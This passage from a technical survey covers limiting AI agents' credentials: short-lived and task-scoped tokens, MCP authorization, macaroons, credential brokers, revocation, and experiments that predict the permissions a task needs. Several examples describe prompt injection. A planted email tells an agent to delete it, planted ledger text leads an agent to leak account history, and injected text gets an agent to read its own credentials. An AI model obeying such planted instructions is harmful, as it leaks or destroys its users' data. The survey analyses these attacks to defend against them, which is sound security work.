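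Resource indicators (RFC 8707) let the runtime give the address of the service it wants a token for. The issuer can put that address in the `aud` field, which prevents one service from reusing the token at another. An issuer that doesn't support the standard may ignore the address, and the token may then work at more services than the runtime intended.

Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) replace the scope label with structured details, such as an action, a type of object and an identifier, so a token can name invoice 4417. The standard defines only the general structure, so each service has to define its own types and decide what their fields mean. Surapani and colleagues think the standard helps but doesn't solve the harder problem of linking a person's request to the right details.

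Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program trade one token for another. The runtime can present the employee's token with its own identity and get back a token for the agent to use on her behalf. The new token can record both identities, and if the accounts agent hands work to a second agent, an `act` field can record that too. South recommends this kind of delegation because agents often sign in exactly as their users would, which leaves investigators unable to tell them apart. The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so the issuer's policy has to ensure that.

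Proof of possession (RFC 9449, or DPoP) adds the key fingerprint to the token. For every request, the runtime signs a statement containing the method, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The accounting service checks this signature against the fingerprint. A thief who has only the token can't produce a new statement, and a copied statement can only be used to repeat the same request shortly afterwards. Services can block such repeats by recording the unique numbers they have seen.

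These proofs make tokens found in logs much less useful to intruders. As Surapani and colleagues note, they don't help when injected text misleads an agent, because the legitimate program still does the signing.

#### Transaction tokens

The accounting service may consist of a dozen smaller programs. If its front end passes the agent's token to all of them, an intruder in any one can collect it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes that the front end exchange the incoming token for an internal one tied to a single transaction.

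The front end sends the agent's token and the details of the request to a token service inside the organisation. That service returns a signed token that lists the purpose, the user, the program that asked for it, and facts that must not change along the way, such as the action and the invoice number. Each internal program checks these before doing its part. In an example from Tulshibagwale and colleagues, a customer buys 100 Microsoft shares, and an intruder who captures the token can't use it to buy 1,000.

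Transaction tokens should last for minutes or less, and the token service must not issue anything that renews them. The example token lasts 360 seconds. A transaction token can outlast the token that the front end exchanged for it, if the organisation's policy allows. If the front end exchanges an agent's five-minute token in its last second, internal programs could accept the resulting 360-second token until about 11 minutes after the agent's token was issued, though most transactions would finish long before then.

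The design also puts a lot of trust in some internal programs. A scheduled job has no incoming token to exchange, so it may name the user in an unsigned message. The token service has to authenticate the job and decide whether it may start such transactions. An intruder who takes over a job with that permission could act for any user the policy lets it name. The token's audience is the whole internal network, so the transaction details must keep one internal program from misusing the token at another.

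### The state of the agent standards

The IETF's OAuth group has reached consensus on the transaction-token draft and planned to send it for final review in December 2026. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is at an earlier stage. The IETF's workload identity group has adopted it and by September 2026 had replaced the July text with its own version. Neither draft is a standard yet, and drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them.

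The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, has rules that apply more directly to agents. Each tool provider runs an MCP server, and the agent's runtime contains an MCP client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July, requires a client to name the server for which it wants a token. A server must refuse any token that the issuer did not intend for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers to pass a client's token to other services. An MCP server that needs data from another service must get a separate token.

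The protocol is much weaker on the other properties of a task-scoped token. It makes authorization optional and recommends short lifetimes without specifying a duration. It uses bearer tokens, and its list of supported standards leaves out rich authorization requests, token exchange and DPoP. Developers can still add these, but an agent can't assume that a server it has never used before supports them.

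The rules apply only to servers that the client reaches over the web. Under the specification, credentials for a server that runs on the same machine as the client should come from the environment, typically an environment variable. Developers run many MCP servers locally, and credentials kept in the environment are among the cached credentials that help intruders spread.

#### Scopes that grow

When a server rejects a client's token because it lacks a needed scope, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that the client request a new token with both the old scopes and the new one. An agent that starts with permission to read invoices, then needs to add a comment and later issue a refund, ends up with one token for all three actions. This is the broad access that a task-scoped token should prevent.

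Without the earlier scopes, a client that switches between operations would keep losing permissions and having to request them again. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, presents the rule as support for long jobs that need more privileges as they go. The rule suits a single long task, but for an agent that handles many small ones, the runtime has to start a new authorization for each and discard the old token, which the specification does not prevent. Users may object, since each new authorization can open another approval screen.

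An extension for companies removes many of those screens. The employee signs in once through the company's identity provider, which issues a signed statement about her. The MCP client exchanges that statement for a token from the tool's own issuer. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which included the extension in its compatibility tests, notes that the extension lets the company control which outside servers its employees' agents may use. This is useful, but it works server by server and does not limit a token to one invoice.

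### What clouds and Kubernetes will issue

Many organisations rely on their platform's short-lived credentials instead of running an issuer for their agents. Neither AWS nor Kubernetes will issue a credential that lasts as little as 300 seconds.

| | AWS role session | Kubernetes service account token |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest lifetime | 900 seconds | 600 seconds |
| Default lifetime | 1 hour | 1 hour |
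| Longest lifetime | Up to 12 hours, depending on the role | Set by the cluster's administrator |
| Can the request narrow the permitted actions? | Yes, with a session policy | No |
| Can the request name an audience? | No | Yes |

The difference in lifetime is modest. An intruder who tries a copied credential after 90 seconds has an 85% chance of success if the lifetime is ten minutes, compared with the 70% and 90% calculated earlier for five and fifteen minutes.

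The differences in scope matter more. A program that starts an AWS session can attach a session policy, which limits the session to permissions that both the role and the policy allow. If the company keeps its invoices as files in AWS storage, the runtime can ask for a session that can only read the file for invoice 4417, even if the role is broad. Organisations can already apply the intersection rule this way, but only to things AWS itself controls.

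AWS also avoids sending the secret with each request. The program instead signs its requests with a secret key issued for the session, so someone who records the traffic doesn't learn the key. An intruder who can read the runtime's memory can still take it.

A Kubernetes token always carries all the permissions of its service account, so the runtime can request a shorter-lived token but not one with fewer permissions. To give each task its own permissions, the administrator would have to create a service account for every kind of task, or software would have to create and delete an account for each task. Kubernetes tokens are therefore better suited to proving which program is running than to authorizing a single task. The runtime can present one to a separate issuer, which creates the five-minute token for invoice 4417.

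### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

An agent often hands part of its job to another agent. Suppose an accounts agent may read all of a supplier's invoices for one morning and asks a helper agent to summarise invoice 4417. The helper should get less authority than the accounts agent. South observed in October 2025 that chains of agents had no clear mechanism for this.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes that the token service issue a replacement token whenever work passes from one agent to the next. The new token keeps the record of the user and the original agent but updates the details of the current agent. The service handles every handoff and can refuse any of them, but it must be available each time.

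Arnar Birgisson and colleagues at Google published another approach, called macaroons, in 2014. The holder of a macaroon can narrow it by adding limits, called caveats, without contacting the issuer. The method depends on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code. The code doesn't reveal the key, and nobody can produce the right code for a new message without the key.

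The accounting service picks a secret key K and an identifier for the grant, and computes

s0 = HMAC(K, id)

To add the first caveat, it uses s0 as the key for the next code, and so on for each caveat after that:

s1 = HMAC(s0, "supplier = Northgate")

s2 = HMAC(s1, "action = read")

The accounts agent receives the identifier, the text of the two caveats and the last code, s2. It never sees K, s0 or s1. To prepare a token for its helper, it adds two more caveats by the same rule:

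s3 = HMAC(s2, "invoice = 4417")

s4 = HMAC(s3, "time before 09:05")

The helper gets the identifier, all four caveats and s4. When it asks for the invoice, the accounting service recomputes the whole chain from K and compares the result with s4. The service then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

Suppose an intruder controls the helper and wants to remove the time limit. They would need the code s3 to go with the shorter list of caveats. They have s4, which the accounts agent computed using s3 as the key, but nobody can work backwards from an HMAC code to its key. Editing a caveat fails for the same reason, because the intruder would need an earlier code to recompute the ones that follow. The intruder can add a caveat such as "invoice = 5000", but this achieves nothing because the service requires every caveat to be true, and no invoice has both that number and the original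 one.

Whoever holds s_n can compute s_(n+1) for any new caveat but can't recover s_(n−1), so authority can only shrink as the token passes from one holder to the next.

The guarantee covers only what each agent receives. The accounts agent still has s2, so an intruder who takes over that agent gets the broader token. If the accounts agent sends the helper both s2 and s4, the helper can ignore the narrower one. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it. The service should refuse a request if it doesn't understand every caveat. The accounting service needs K to check macaroons, and anyone with K can create them, so each service should have its own key.

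*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes two systems that limit what agents can do with their credentials. CAPMAS chooses a scope by matching the meaning of the task to the available permissions, then issues macaroons, which are tokens that agents can narrow further. AIP uses signed credentials to limit the authority one agent passes to another to particular calls. Zhou and Zhang point out that a model may choose the initial scope, while cryptography only prevents later agents from exceeding it. If CAPMAS chose "all invoices" for the first token when the task needed fewer, the cryptography would enforce that overly broad limit.

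### What expiry does not stop

Expiry limits how long a copied token works. Intruders can get around that limit in four ways, and the designers of these systems have a defense against each, though some defenses are incomplete.

#### Misuse before the token expires

At ten requests a second, an intruder can make 3,000 requests before a five-minute token expires. If the token covers every invoice, that may be enough to copy all of them.

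Designers rely mainly on narrow scope to limit what an intruder can do by reusing a stolen token. If the token only allows reading invoice 4417, 3,000 requests will return nothing but that invoice. Proof of possession, which requires the sender to hold a key tied to the token, helps if the intruder has copied the token but not the key. For a payment or deletion, a service can also accept each token's unique number once and refuse it afterwards.

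Making the lifetime even shorter helps less than it seems to, because if tokens last 30 seconds, a brief failure at the issuer stops every agent that depends on it. Carleton therefore recommends lifetimes "as short as system availability constraints allow", though this is not very precise.

#### An intruder who keeps asking for tokens

An intruder who controls the runtime doesn't need to save any tokens, because they can use the runtime to request new ones. The platform will confirm that each request comes from the accounts agent, because it does. Security hardware can prevent the intruder from copying the private key to another machine, but not from using it where it is.

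The issuer can make this harder by requiring each request to include evidence of a current task, such as a recent token from the employee. The intruder can then ask only while the employee has work in progress, and only for what she could do herself. For risky actions, Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the issuer ask the employee directly for approval, for example through a notification on her phone. The agent must not treat a click in its own window as approval, because an intruder who controls the agent could fake the click. They admit that the existing standard for such notifications is poorly suited to questions that come up during a task.

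Suppose an intruder spends eight hours on a runtime that handles 50 invoices an hour. Task-scoped tokens limit them to the 400 invoices that pass through in that time, whereas one broad token could let them read the whole archive in the first few minutes and leave. The slower access gives defenders time to notice. The issuer's log also helps, because a request for an invoice that nobody asked the agent to read stands out.

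Switching off an agent doesn't end its access immediately either. In Carleton's design, the platform stops signing statements for it, but the agent can still exchange the last statement for an access token and use that until it expires. With a 300-second lifetime for each, access could continue for up to ten minutes.

#### Stolen refresh tokens

OAuth lets an issuer provide a refresh token along with the access token. When the access token expires, the client sends the refresh token to the issuer and gets a new access token without involving the user. Refresh tokens often last for weeks, and someone who steals one can keep getting new five-minute access tokens until it expires.

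Some designs, including Carleton's proposal and the transaction-token draft, avoid the problem by forbidding issuers to provide refresh tokens. The agent has to prove its identity again for each new token. That's reasonable for agents running on a platform that can confirm their identity, but much harder to do on an employee's laptop.

MCP permits refresh tokens, and it requires issuers to replace them at each use for public clients, which are programs such as desktop apps that can't keep a secret. Each of these tokens therefore works only once. If a thief uses one before the real client does, the issuer can detect the reuse when the client presents the same token, and can then cancel the whole series. But if the real client is never used again, the thief can keep getting new tokens.

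Another remedy is to tie the refresh token to the client's private key, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes a way to do this for both access and refresh tokens, and to extend the method to MCP. The proposal is one engineer's draft, and it doesn't help if the intruder controls the client.

#### Stolen signing keys

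Someone who steals the issuer's signing key can forge a validly signed token for any user and any service that trusts the key, with any expiry time. In 2023 an intruder group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and read email at more than 20 organisations.

Issuers limit the danger of forged tokens by keeping the signing key in dedicated hardware, which signs tokens without releasing the key, and by replacing the key regularly. Each token identifies the key that signed it, so an issuer can introduce a new key before withdrawing the old one. Tokens forged with a stolen key work until services drop the old public key, which can take a while because services keep copies to avoid fetching it for every request.

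Carleton also wants hosting platforms to use a separate issuer for each customer, and wants the services that trust those issuers to keep each issuer's keys separate. Someone who steals one customer's key then can't forge tokens for another customer's agents, as long as the platform uses a different key for each issuer. Services that check each token with the issuer are better protected, because the issuer has no record of a forged one.

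## Brokers that hold the credential for the agent, and early revocation

An intruder can still copy a five-minute token for invoice 4417. An organisation can avoid this by giving the credential to a broker, a trusted service that makes requests on the agent's behalf. The agent sends the broker a request with no usable secret in it. The broker checks that the task allows the request, attaches the credential, calls the accounting service, logs the call and passes back the answer.

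### How MiniScope chooses and enforces permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a broker for assistants that work with a person's own accounts, such as Gmail and Slack. The broker stores the person's credentials, and the agent starts with no permissions. When the person asks for something, the agent submits a plan of the calls it expects to make. Because the plan may be wrong or shaped by injected text, the broker uses it only to calculate the smallest set of permissions that would cover those calls, then asks the person to approve any she hasn't already granted.

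These permissions are the services' own OAuth scopes. MiniScope learns from public documentation which calls each scope allows. Several scopes often allow the same call, as they do for 24 of the 37 calls in Google Calendar, so the broker has to choose between them. It solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v), so that at least one chosen scope allows each call in the plan

Here x(v) is 1 if the broker chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of calls that v allows. Suppose a plan needs to read an invoice and a supplier's address. One scope allows four calls, including reading the invoice. Another allows five, including reading the address. A third allows six, including both. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would give a total cost of 4 + 5 = 9, so the broker chooses the third scope, which has a cost of 6.

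Counting calls is a crude way to measure danger. If one suitable scope allows five calls, including deletion, and another allows six that only read, the formula ranks the first as safer. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute a different measure, but someone then has to decide how many reads are as bad as one deletion.

Once the person approves, the agent gets a session token that works only at the broker, and attaches it to each call. The broker checks the session's permissions and, if the call is allowed, replaces the token with the person's real credential and forwards the request. When the session ends, the broker discards its permissions, except any the person set to "Always allow". These carry over to every later session, so someone who is tired of prompts can gradually give the agent broad standing access.

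In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds deletion to its plan, which requires a broader scope, and the user sees the new request and refuses. If the session already had that scope, MiniScope would allow the deletion, because it checks which kinds of call the agent makes, not whether each one serves the user's purpose.

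The design also removes a safeguard. With a task-scoped token, the accounting service itself rejects a request for the wrong invoice. If the broker uses the person's full credential, the service accepts any request that person could make, so it won't block a request for the wrong invoice when the broker's check fails.

### Brokers in commercial use

Cloudflare, a network and cloud company, released a broker for agents in April 2026. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), the agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and a small program outside the sandbox intercepts its web requests. If the code contacts a private code repository, the program adds the secret and forwards the request, so the secret is never in the sandbox.

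Because the customer writes the interception program, the program can enforce almost any rule. It can use a different secret for each sandbox, or log and refuse every request that isn't a read. It can also change the rules during a job, for example by letting the agent download software packages and then cutting off its network access. The program has to decrypt encrypted traffic to inspect it, so the broker can see everything the agent exchanges with those services.

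Anthropic moved to a broker after first running code generated by its Claude models in the same container as the credentials. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, a prompt injection then only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker who stole the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers considered narrower tokens, but thought these assumed limits on what Claude could do with restricted access that might not hold as models improved. Instead, they put the tokens for outside tools in a vault. A proxy receives a token for the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the tool.

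Many command-line tools can't start without a key. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a broker setup for these tools in which the sandbox holds a placeholder. The real key replaces the placeholder at the edge of the network, only on requests to domains the customer has allowed. This works for tools that send the key itself. A tool that signs requests with its key, as AWS's tools do, would produce an invalid signature with the placeholder, so the broker would have to sign the request again.

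### What a broker adds to a short-lived token

A broker leaves the agent very little to leak. The real key isn't on the agent's machine, so it can't end up in the model's output or the agent's logs. A thief might copy a session token or a placeholder, but neither works at the accounting service.

A broker also helps with older services that accept only a fixed password or key. Cloudflare points out that many services can't exchange a workload identity for a short-lived token, and that some don't offer detailed permissions. A company can leave such a service unchanged, keep the service's key in the broker, and write a rule there that lets the agent read only invoice 4417. The key is still broad and long-lived, but the company has only one copy to protect. If the key leaks, an administrator can replace it in the broker instead of in every agent. In Anthropic's system, running sessions use the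 new key from their next call.

### Objections to brokers

#### The broker becomes the best target

An intruder who takes over a broker may get every credential in it, and an over-privileged broker played a part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The argument for brokers is that credentials have to be stored somewhere, and one well-guarded service is easier to protect than hundreds of sandboxes running model-written code. That argument holds only if the broker runs none of that code and has no more access than its agents need. A company can also run separate brokers for payments and email, so that a break-in at one doesn't expose both.

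Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a broker that can't open its own store without the user:

1. The agent proposes one exact operation, o, such as paying a named supplier a certain amount. The broker adds a random number, r, that it will accept only once.
2. The user's device shows her the operation. If she approves, the device signs a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of r and o. It also derives a key that unlocks the broker's store, and sends both to the broker.
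3. The broker recomputes the hash from the operation it is about to perform. If the signature matches, the broker unlocks the secret, makes the call and returns only the result to the agent.

If the agent changes the amount after approval, the hash changes and the broker refuses. Someone who copies the broker's disk gets only encrypted data, but an intruder who reads the broker's memory during an operation may still get the secrets. Yu and colleagues rely on secure hardware to prevent that.

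They compared four existing secret managers and credential proxies and judged that none ties the use of a secret to a single operation that the user approved. If every operation needed its own approval, an accounts agent that handles 50 invoices an hour would interrupt someone 50 times an hour. The protocol therefore allows standing approvals for low-risk work such as reading an inbox, but the broker then has to keep the unlocking key for as long as the approval lasts, which gives up part of the protection.

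#### A misled agent can still ask for permitted actions

The broker will attach a valid credential to a harmful request if its rules allow the request. Suppose a reconciliation agent is allowed to read two ledgers and open support cases with a payment processor. An attacker plants instructions in a ledger, and the agent follows them by attaching the full account history to a support case. The rules permit each action, but the combination leaks the data.

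In *The Agent Access Model*, a reference architecture on Cloudflare's blog, Silverlock proposes removing permissions as a task proceeds. Before the agent sees protected data, the system closes the paths that data could leave by. In Silverlock's version of this example, the broker holds back the processor's report until every enforcement point has confirmed that access to support cases is off. The agent can then finish only by posting a summary to the finance team, in a fixed format with no free text. Nothing can restore the removed permissions during that task.

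This is better than asking the model to be careful, though it moves the work to whoever classifies the data and defines the formats. It doesn't help if the intruder can read the finance team's channel. The agent might also change a request between the broker's check and the call. Proof of possession wouldn't reveal this, because the signed statement doesn't cover the request's body. Silverlock therefore requires the software to freeze the complete request, check it, and send that same copy.

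#### Every call depends on the broker

If a broker works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the services behind it, it adds about 43 minutes of downtime a month. An agent with a five-minute token can keep working through a short failure of the issuer. That advantage is smaller if each task needs a new token, because the issuer's failure then stops new tasks too. Cloudflare runs its interception program on the same machine as the sandbox, which avoids a trip to a central server for each call.

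The designer must also decide what happens when the broker can't reach its rules. In Silverlock, the broker refuses the request. Otherwise, an intruder could gain access by causing an outage.

### Cancelling authority before it expires

A broker can end an agent's access on its next call, because every call passes through it. A service that checks tokens offline has no such opportunity. If an administrator cancels a token with lifetime L at age a, the service keeps accepting it for another

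L − a

A cancellation at a random moment takes effect after an average delay of L/2, or half the token's lifetime. That is two and a half minutes for a five-minute token and half an hour for a one-hour token, plus any allowance for clock differences. The service could check every token with the issuer, but each request would then depend on the issuer.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a way to shorten the delay without that dependence. A parent agent signs a short message, or heartbeat, every ten seconds. Its helpers must include a recent heartbeat whenever they prove their identity, and services check it with a stored public key and their own clock. When an operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop, and all its helpers lose access within about 40 seconds.

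Deochake calculates that the delay is 90 times shorter than with an OAuth token that lasts an hour. Compared with a five-minute token, it is only 7.5 times shorter. The method also can't distinguish a stopped parent from a broken network connection, so a network fault can cut off agents that are working properly. If an intruder steals the parent's heartbeat key, the operator has to tell every service to reject it.

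#### Withdrawing one delegation

Ending a task should end the authority of every agent that depended on it, but some agents work for several others. Suppose the accounts agent and the refunds agent have each authorized the same summarizing agent. If an administrator withdraws the accounts agent's delegation, the summarizing agent should keep working for the refunds agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as the edges of a graph, G, that starts from trusted roots. For a given permission, withdrawing edge e should remove authority from

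reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

These are the agents that had a path from a root before the withdrawal but have none afterwards. In the example, there are no such agents. A simpler system that cancels everything below the withdrawn edge would wrongly stop the summariser and the translator. A system that tracks only its own organisation's agents can leave a helper running at another company after the helper's only source of authority has gone.

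The researchers replayed 1,960 withdrawals using records from test workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They defined the right result as the one the VERA rule gives, so that rule was right every time. Cancelling everything below the edge gave the right result in 35.7% of cases, and cancelling within one organisation did so in 49%. The replay is useful for showing how often these simpler rules differ from VERA, but it covers only workflows the researchers designed.

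Administrators also can't calculate the effects of several withdrawals separately and add up the results. Withdrawing only the accounts agent's delegation, or only the refunds agent's, leaves the summariser with authority, so each calculation lists no agents to cut off, but withdrawing both removes the summariser's authority. When Liu and colleagues tested batches of withdrawals on random graphs, adding up separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of them.

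Under VERA's rule, one valid source of authority is enough for an agent to keep its access. That works when a task ends, but it's dangerous if an intruder has taken over the summariser, because the refunds agent's delegation would preserve the intruder's access. In that case, an administrator should cancel the summariser itself. Liu and colleagues also leave open how services are notified of a withdrawal, and until they are, they may keep accepting the old authority.

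#### When the reasons for a permission change

A permission can become unjustified even though nobody has withdrawn it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that its owner tested under normal market conditions. If the market becomes much more volatile, those tests no longer support letting the agent trade alone. The proposed system, ACCA, records which evidence supports each permission. When the evidence stops applying, it recalculates the agent's authority, perhaps lowering its trading limit or requiring a person's approval.

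Each change in authority increases a counter, which Shajari calls an epoch. Suppose the system approves an order in epoch 41 and places it in a queue. The agent's limit then falls, and the counter moves to 42. Just before the order reaches the broker's market connection, a final check compares the two numbers and rejects the order because they differ. Without that check, the order would go through under a limit that no longer applied.

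ACCA can also restore authority when new evidence supports it, up to a ceiling that the owner sets. Silverlock forbids this within a task. Silverlock's stricter rule is safer where outsiders can influence what the system counts as evidence, but a trading agent that runs for months could hardly work without some way to regain lost authority. Shajari tested ACCA only in a simulated trading system, so it is unclear how well anyone could list the relevant evidence for an ordinary office agent.

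#### What cancellation can't undo

Cancelling a credential doesn't cancel a request that the agent has already submitted. Zhou and Zhang explain that only the service carrying out the request can stop it, and that nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. If a payment request times out and the agent then loses its authority, the agent can't try again, but the payment may still have gone through. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and counting its amount against the task's limit until the service confirms what happened.

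### One lasting identity, or a new one for each run

Brokers and issuers must both identify the calling agent. An organisation can register one identity for the accounts agent and use it for years, or create a new one each time the agent starts a task.

The best argument for giving an agent a lasting identity is accountability. The identity can have a named owner, a reviewed list of permissions, and a single switch that disables it. Investigators can compare what the agent did today with what it did last month. Outside services that require registration also need to approve the agent only once. An organisation also has to know which agents it runs before it can limit them. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrowly defined roles may read or change sensitive data beyond its intended permissions.

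Silverlock makes the best case for giving each run its own identity. A nightly job that takes ten minutes doesn't need an identity that works for the rest of the day. Each run gets its own task-scoped credential, so administrators can tell from the logs which run read a record, as well as which program. If a run reads protected data, the resulting restrictions apply to that run and end with it. With a lasting identity, they would either carry over to unrelated work or be lost. Administrators write one policy template for each kind of task rather than a policy for each run.

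The two can be combined, as they are in Silverlock's own example. The reconciliation service has a broad, lasting identity, which it exchanges for a narrow credential at the start of each run. This is sensible, but it makes the lasting identity more valuable to steal than the credential, because it can start new runs. Like a workload identity, it should give no access by itself, and it should stay outside the sandbox where the agent's code runs.

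Neither kind of identity settles whose permissions apply when several people share an agent. If Alice can see revenue figures and Bob can't, an agent that summarises them for Alice might later repeat them to Bob. Running the agent separately for each person prevents this, provided the runs don't share memory or saved answers, but then the agent can't work with the team as a group. The alternative is to give the agent only the permissions that Alice and Bob share. Silverlock doesn't think anyone can yet build a complete system that avoids this choice.

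## Experiments on matching an agent's permissions to its task

An issuer or a broker enforces a list of permissions, and somebody has to write that list before the task runs. If the list is too long (over-granting), the agent has access it doesn't need, which an intruder could use. If it is too short (under-granting), the agent gets stuck partway through the task. Several research groups have tested how well software can write the list from a description of the task.

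### Predicting permissions from the request

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used 600 requests to office agents at a fictional software company with six departments. A language model wrote the requests from the company's policy document. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the smallest set of permissions it needed, from a list of 15 that includes reading the company wiki, running code, reading databases and emailing outsiders. Each permission corresponds to a credential or restriction that a company could put in place. Noyan trained a classifier on 500 of the requests to predict these labels and tested it on the other 100.

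The system grants a permission only if the department's role limit allows it and the classifier predicts that the task needs it. A final layer of rules removes risky combinations of permissions. This is close to the three-way intersection that a careful issuer applies, and the classifier supplies the part that depends on the task.

Noyan gives each permission a risk weight of 3, 2 or 1, and the weights of all 15 add up to 31. The results use five measures:

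| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Overshoot | Share of tasks that get at least one permission they don't need |
| Undershoot | Share of tasks that lose at least one permission they need |
| Excess risk | Total weight of the unneeded permissions granted, averaged over all tasks |
| Precision | Share of grants that were correct, worked out for each permission and then averaged |
| Elimination | Weight of all the permissions withheld, as a percentage of 31 |

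Suppose an engineer asks an agent to summarise a wiki page, an example from Noyan's earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). The engineering role allows 13 permissions with a total weight of 26, so the role limit alone eliminates 5 of the 31 points, or 16%. If the classifier then keeps only the low-risk permission to read the wiki, with a weight of 1, elimination rises to 97%. If it also grants database access, with a weight of 3, elimination falls to 87% and the task counts towards overshoot, with an excess risk of 3. A classifier that withheld everything would score 100% even though the agent couldn't open the page, so elimination means little unless undershoot is considered too.

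On the 100 test tasks, role limits alone eliminated 27.9% of the weight, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. On average, about 4.9 of the 31 points remained, and only about 0.5 of those were for access the tasks didn't need.

However, the classifier withheld a needed permission (undershoot) in 21% of tasks, and role limits raised that to 23%. An agent that handles 50 such tasks an hour would lack a permission it needed about ten times an hour. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that real deployment would require undershoot below 10% and precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions.

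#### Comparing three classifiers

Noyan compared a simple word-counting method, a small language model (RoBERTa-large) trained on the 500 requests, and a general-purpose model (Claude Haiku 4.5) given only six examples.

| | Word counting | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Undershoot | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Excess risk | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Precision | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |

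The table shows RoBERTa-large's results at its standard settings. The elimination results use stricter settings, which lowered the model's excess risk to 0.53 and raised its precision to 0.915 without changing undershoot. An even stricter setting raised precision to 0.941 but increased undershoot to 27%. At its most permissive setting, Haiku gave 90% of tasks everything they needed, with an excess risk of 2.88.

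RoBERTa-large took about 14 minutes to train on one modest graphics processor, and a company can run it without sending task descriptions to an outside provider. Noyan argues that such a classifier needn't become more capable as agents do, because it reads the user's request and doesn't judge the agent's behaviour. That seems right for short requests like these, but less so for long jobs whose requirements are hard to tell from the request.

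Noyan blames much of the remaining error on the permission list. Database access accounts for 34% of the excess risk, and a single permission covers both harmless and sensitive records, so even a perfect classifier couldn't separate them. Replacing the classifier's decision on outside email with a fixed list of approved cases improved precision to 0.940 and cut undershoot to 18%. But undershoot, the failure that kept the system below its standard, has no obvious single fix because it is spread almost evenly over twelve permissions. Splitting permissions more finely could make undershoot worse, since the classifier would have more chances to leave one out.

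#### What the prohibition rules cost

The rules remove one permission from a dangerous pair. One rule bars any agent that can read uploaded files from making outgoing web requests, because such an agent could send a confidential file to an outsider. The rules removed nothing when applied to RoBERTa-large's output, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair.

Noyan then removed the classifier to see what the rules would do if an attacker got around it. The rules reduced the risk weight of three departments' role limits by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. Every role includes permission to read uploaded files, so analysts' agents lost web access even for tasks with no uploaded files. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. A check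 applied only when the agent tried to use the second permission would avoid nearly all of these blocks, but Noyan hasn't tested one.

#### How reliable the answer key is

All these figures depend on the labels being right. To check them, Noyan had one expert relabel 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's answers. The expert and the model disagreed about at least one permission in 20 tasks. On review, the expert was wrong in ten of these, the model was wrong in eight, and two stayed ambiguous. So an expert working carefully misjudged the permissions for one in six of these short office tasks. The same expert also settled the disagreements, which may have inflated the final agreement.

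The role limits had errors too. In the first version, the labels included a permission outside the department's limit 46 times, mostly because whoever wrote the limits had overlooked ordinary work. Revising the policy and regenerating the tasks cut this to three. The test tasks come from the same six departments as the training tasks, and none contains planted instructions, so the results don't show how the classifier would perform at another company or under attack.

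*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests by experiment which permissions a coding task needs. The software removes one permission, reruns the task in a sandbox and tests the result. If the output still passes, the task didn't need that permission. This is better evidence than opinion, but the method requires a task with automatic tests, and its results come too late for a task that will run only once.

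### Checking each requested tool against the task

An agent could request any tools it wants, and the issuer could judge each request. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a trusted proxy record the user's original words and pass them to the issuer. A language model at the issuer compares these words with the name and description of each tool the agent requests, and the issuer puts only the matching tools in the token.

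To test the idea, the Cisco researchers collected tools from 12 public MCP servers and had a model write tasks that needed one, two or three of them. They mixed requests for the correct tools with requests for wrong ones. 80% of the wrong tools came from the same server as the correct tool, so that many of the wrong requests looked plausible. GPT-4o then judged each request. Recall is the share of needed tools that GPT-4o approved, and precision is the share of its approvals that were correct.

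| Tools the task needs | Precision | Recall | Recall on a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Two | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Three | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

A task fails if the issuer refuses any tool it needs, so tasks that need more tools are more likely to fail. If each of three tools has an independent 57% chance of approval, all three are approved only 0.57³ = 19% of the time, and the other 81% of tasks fail. The researchers reported a rate close to this, with 78% of three-tool tasks losing at least one tool they needed.

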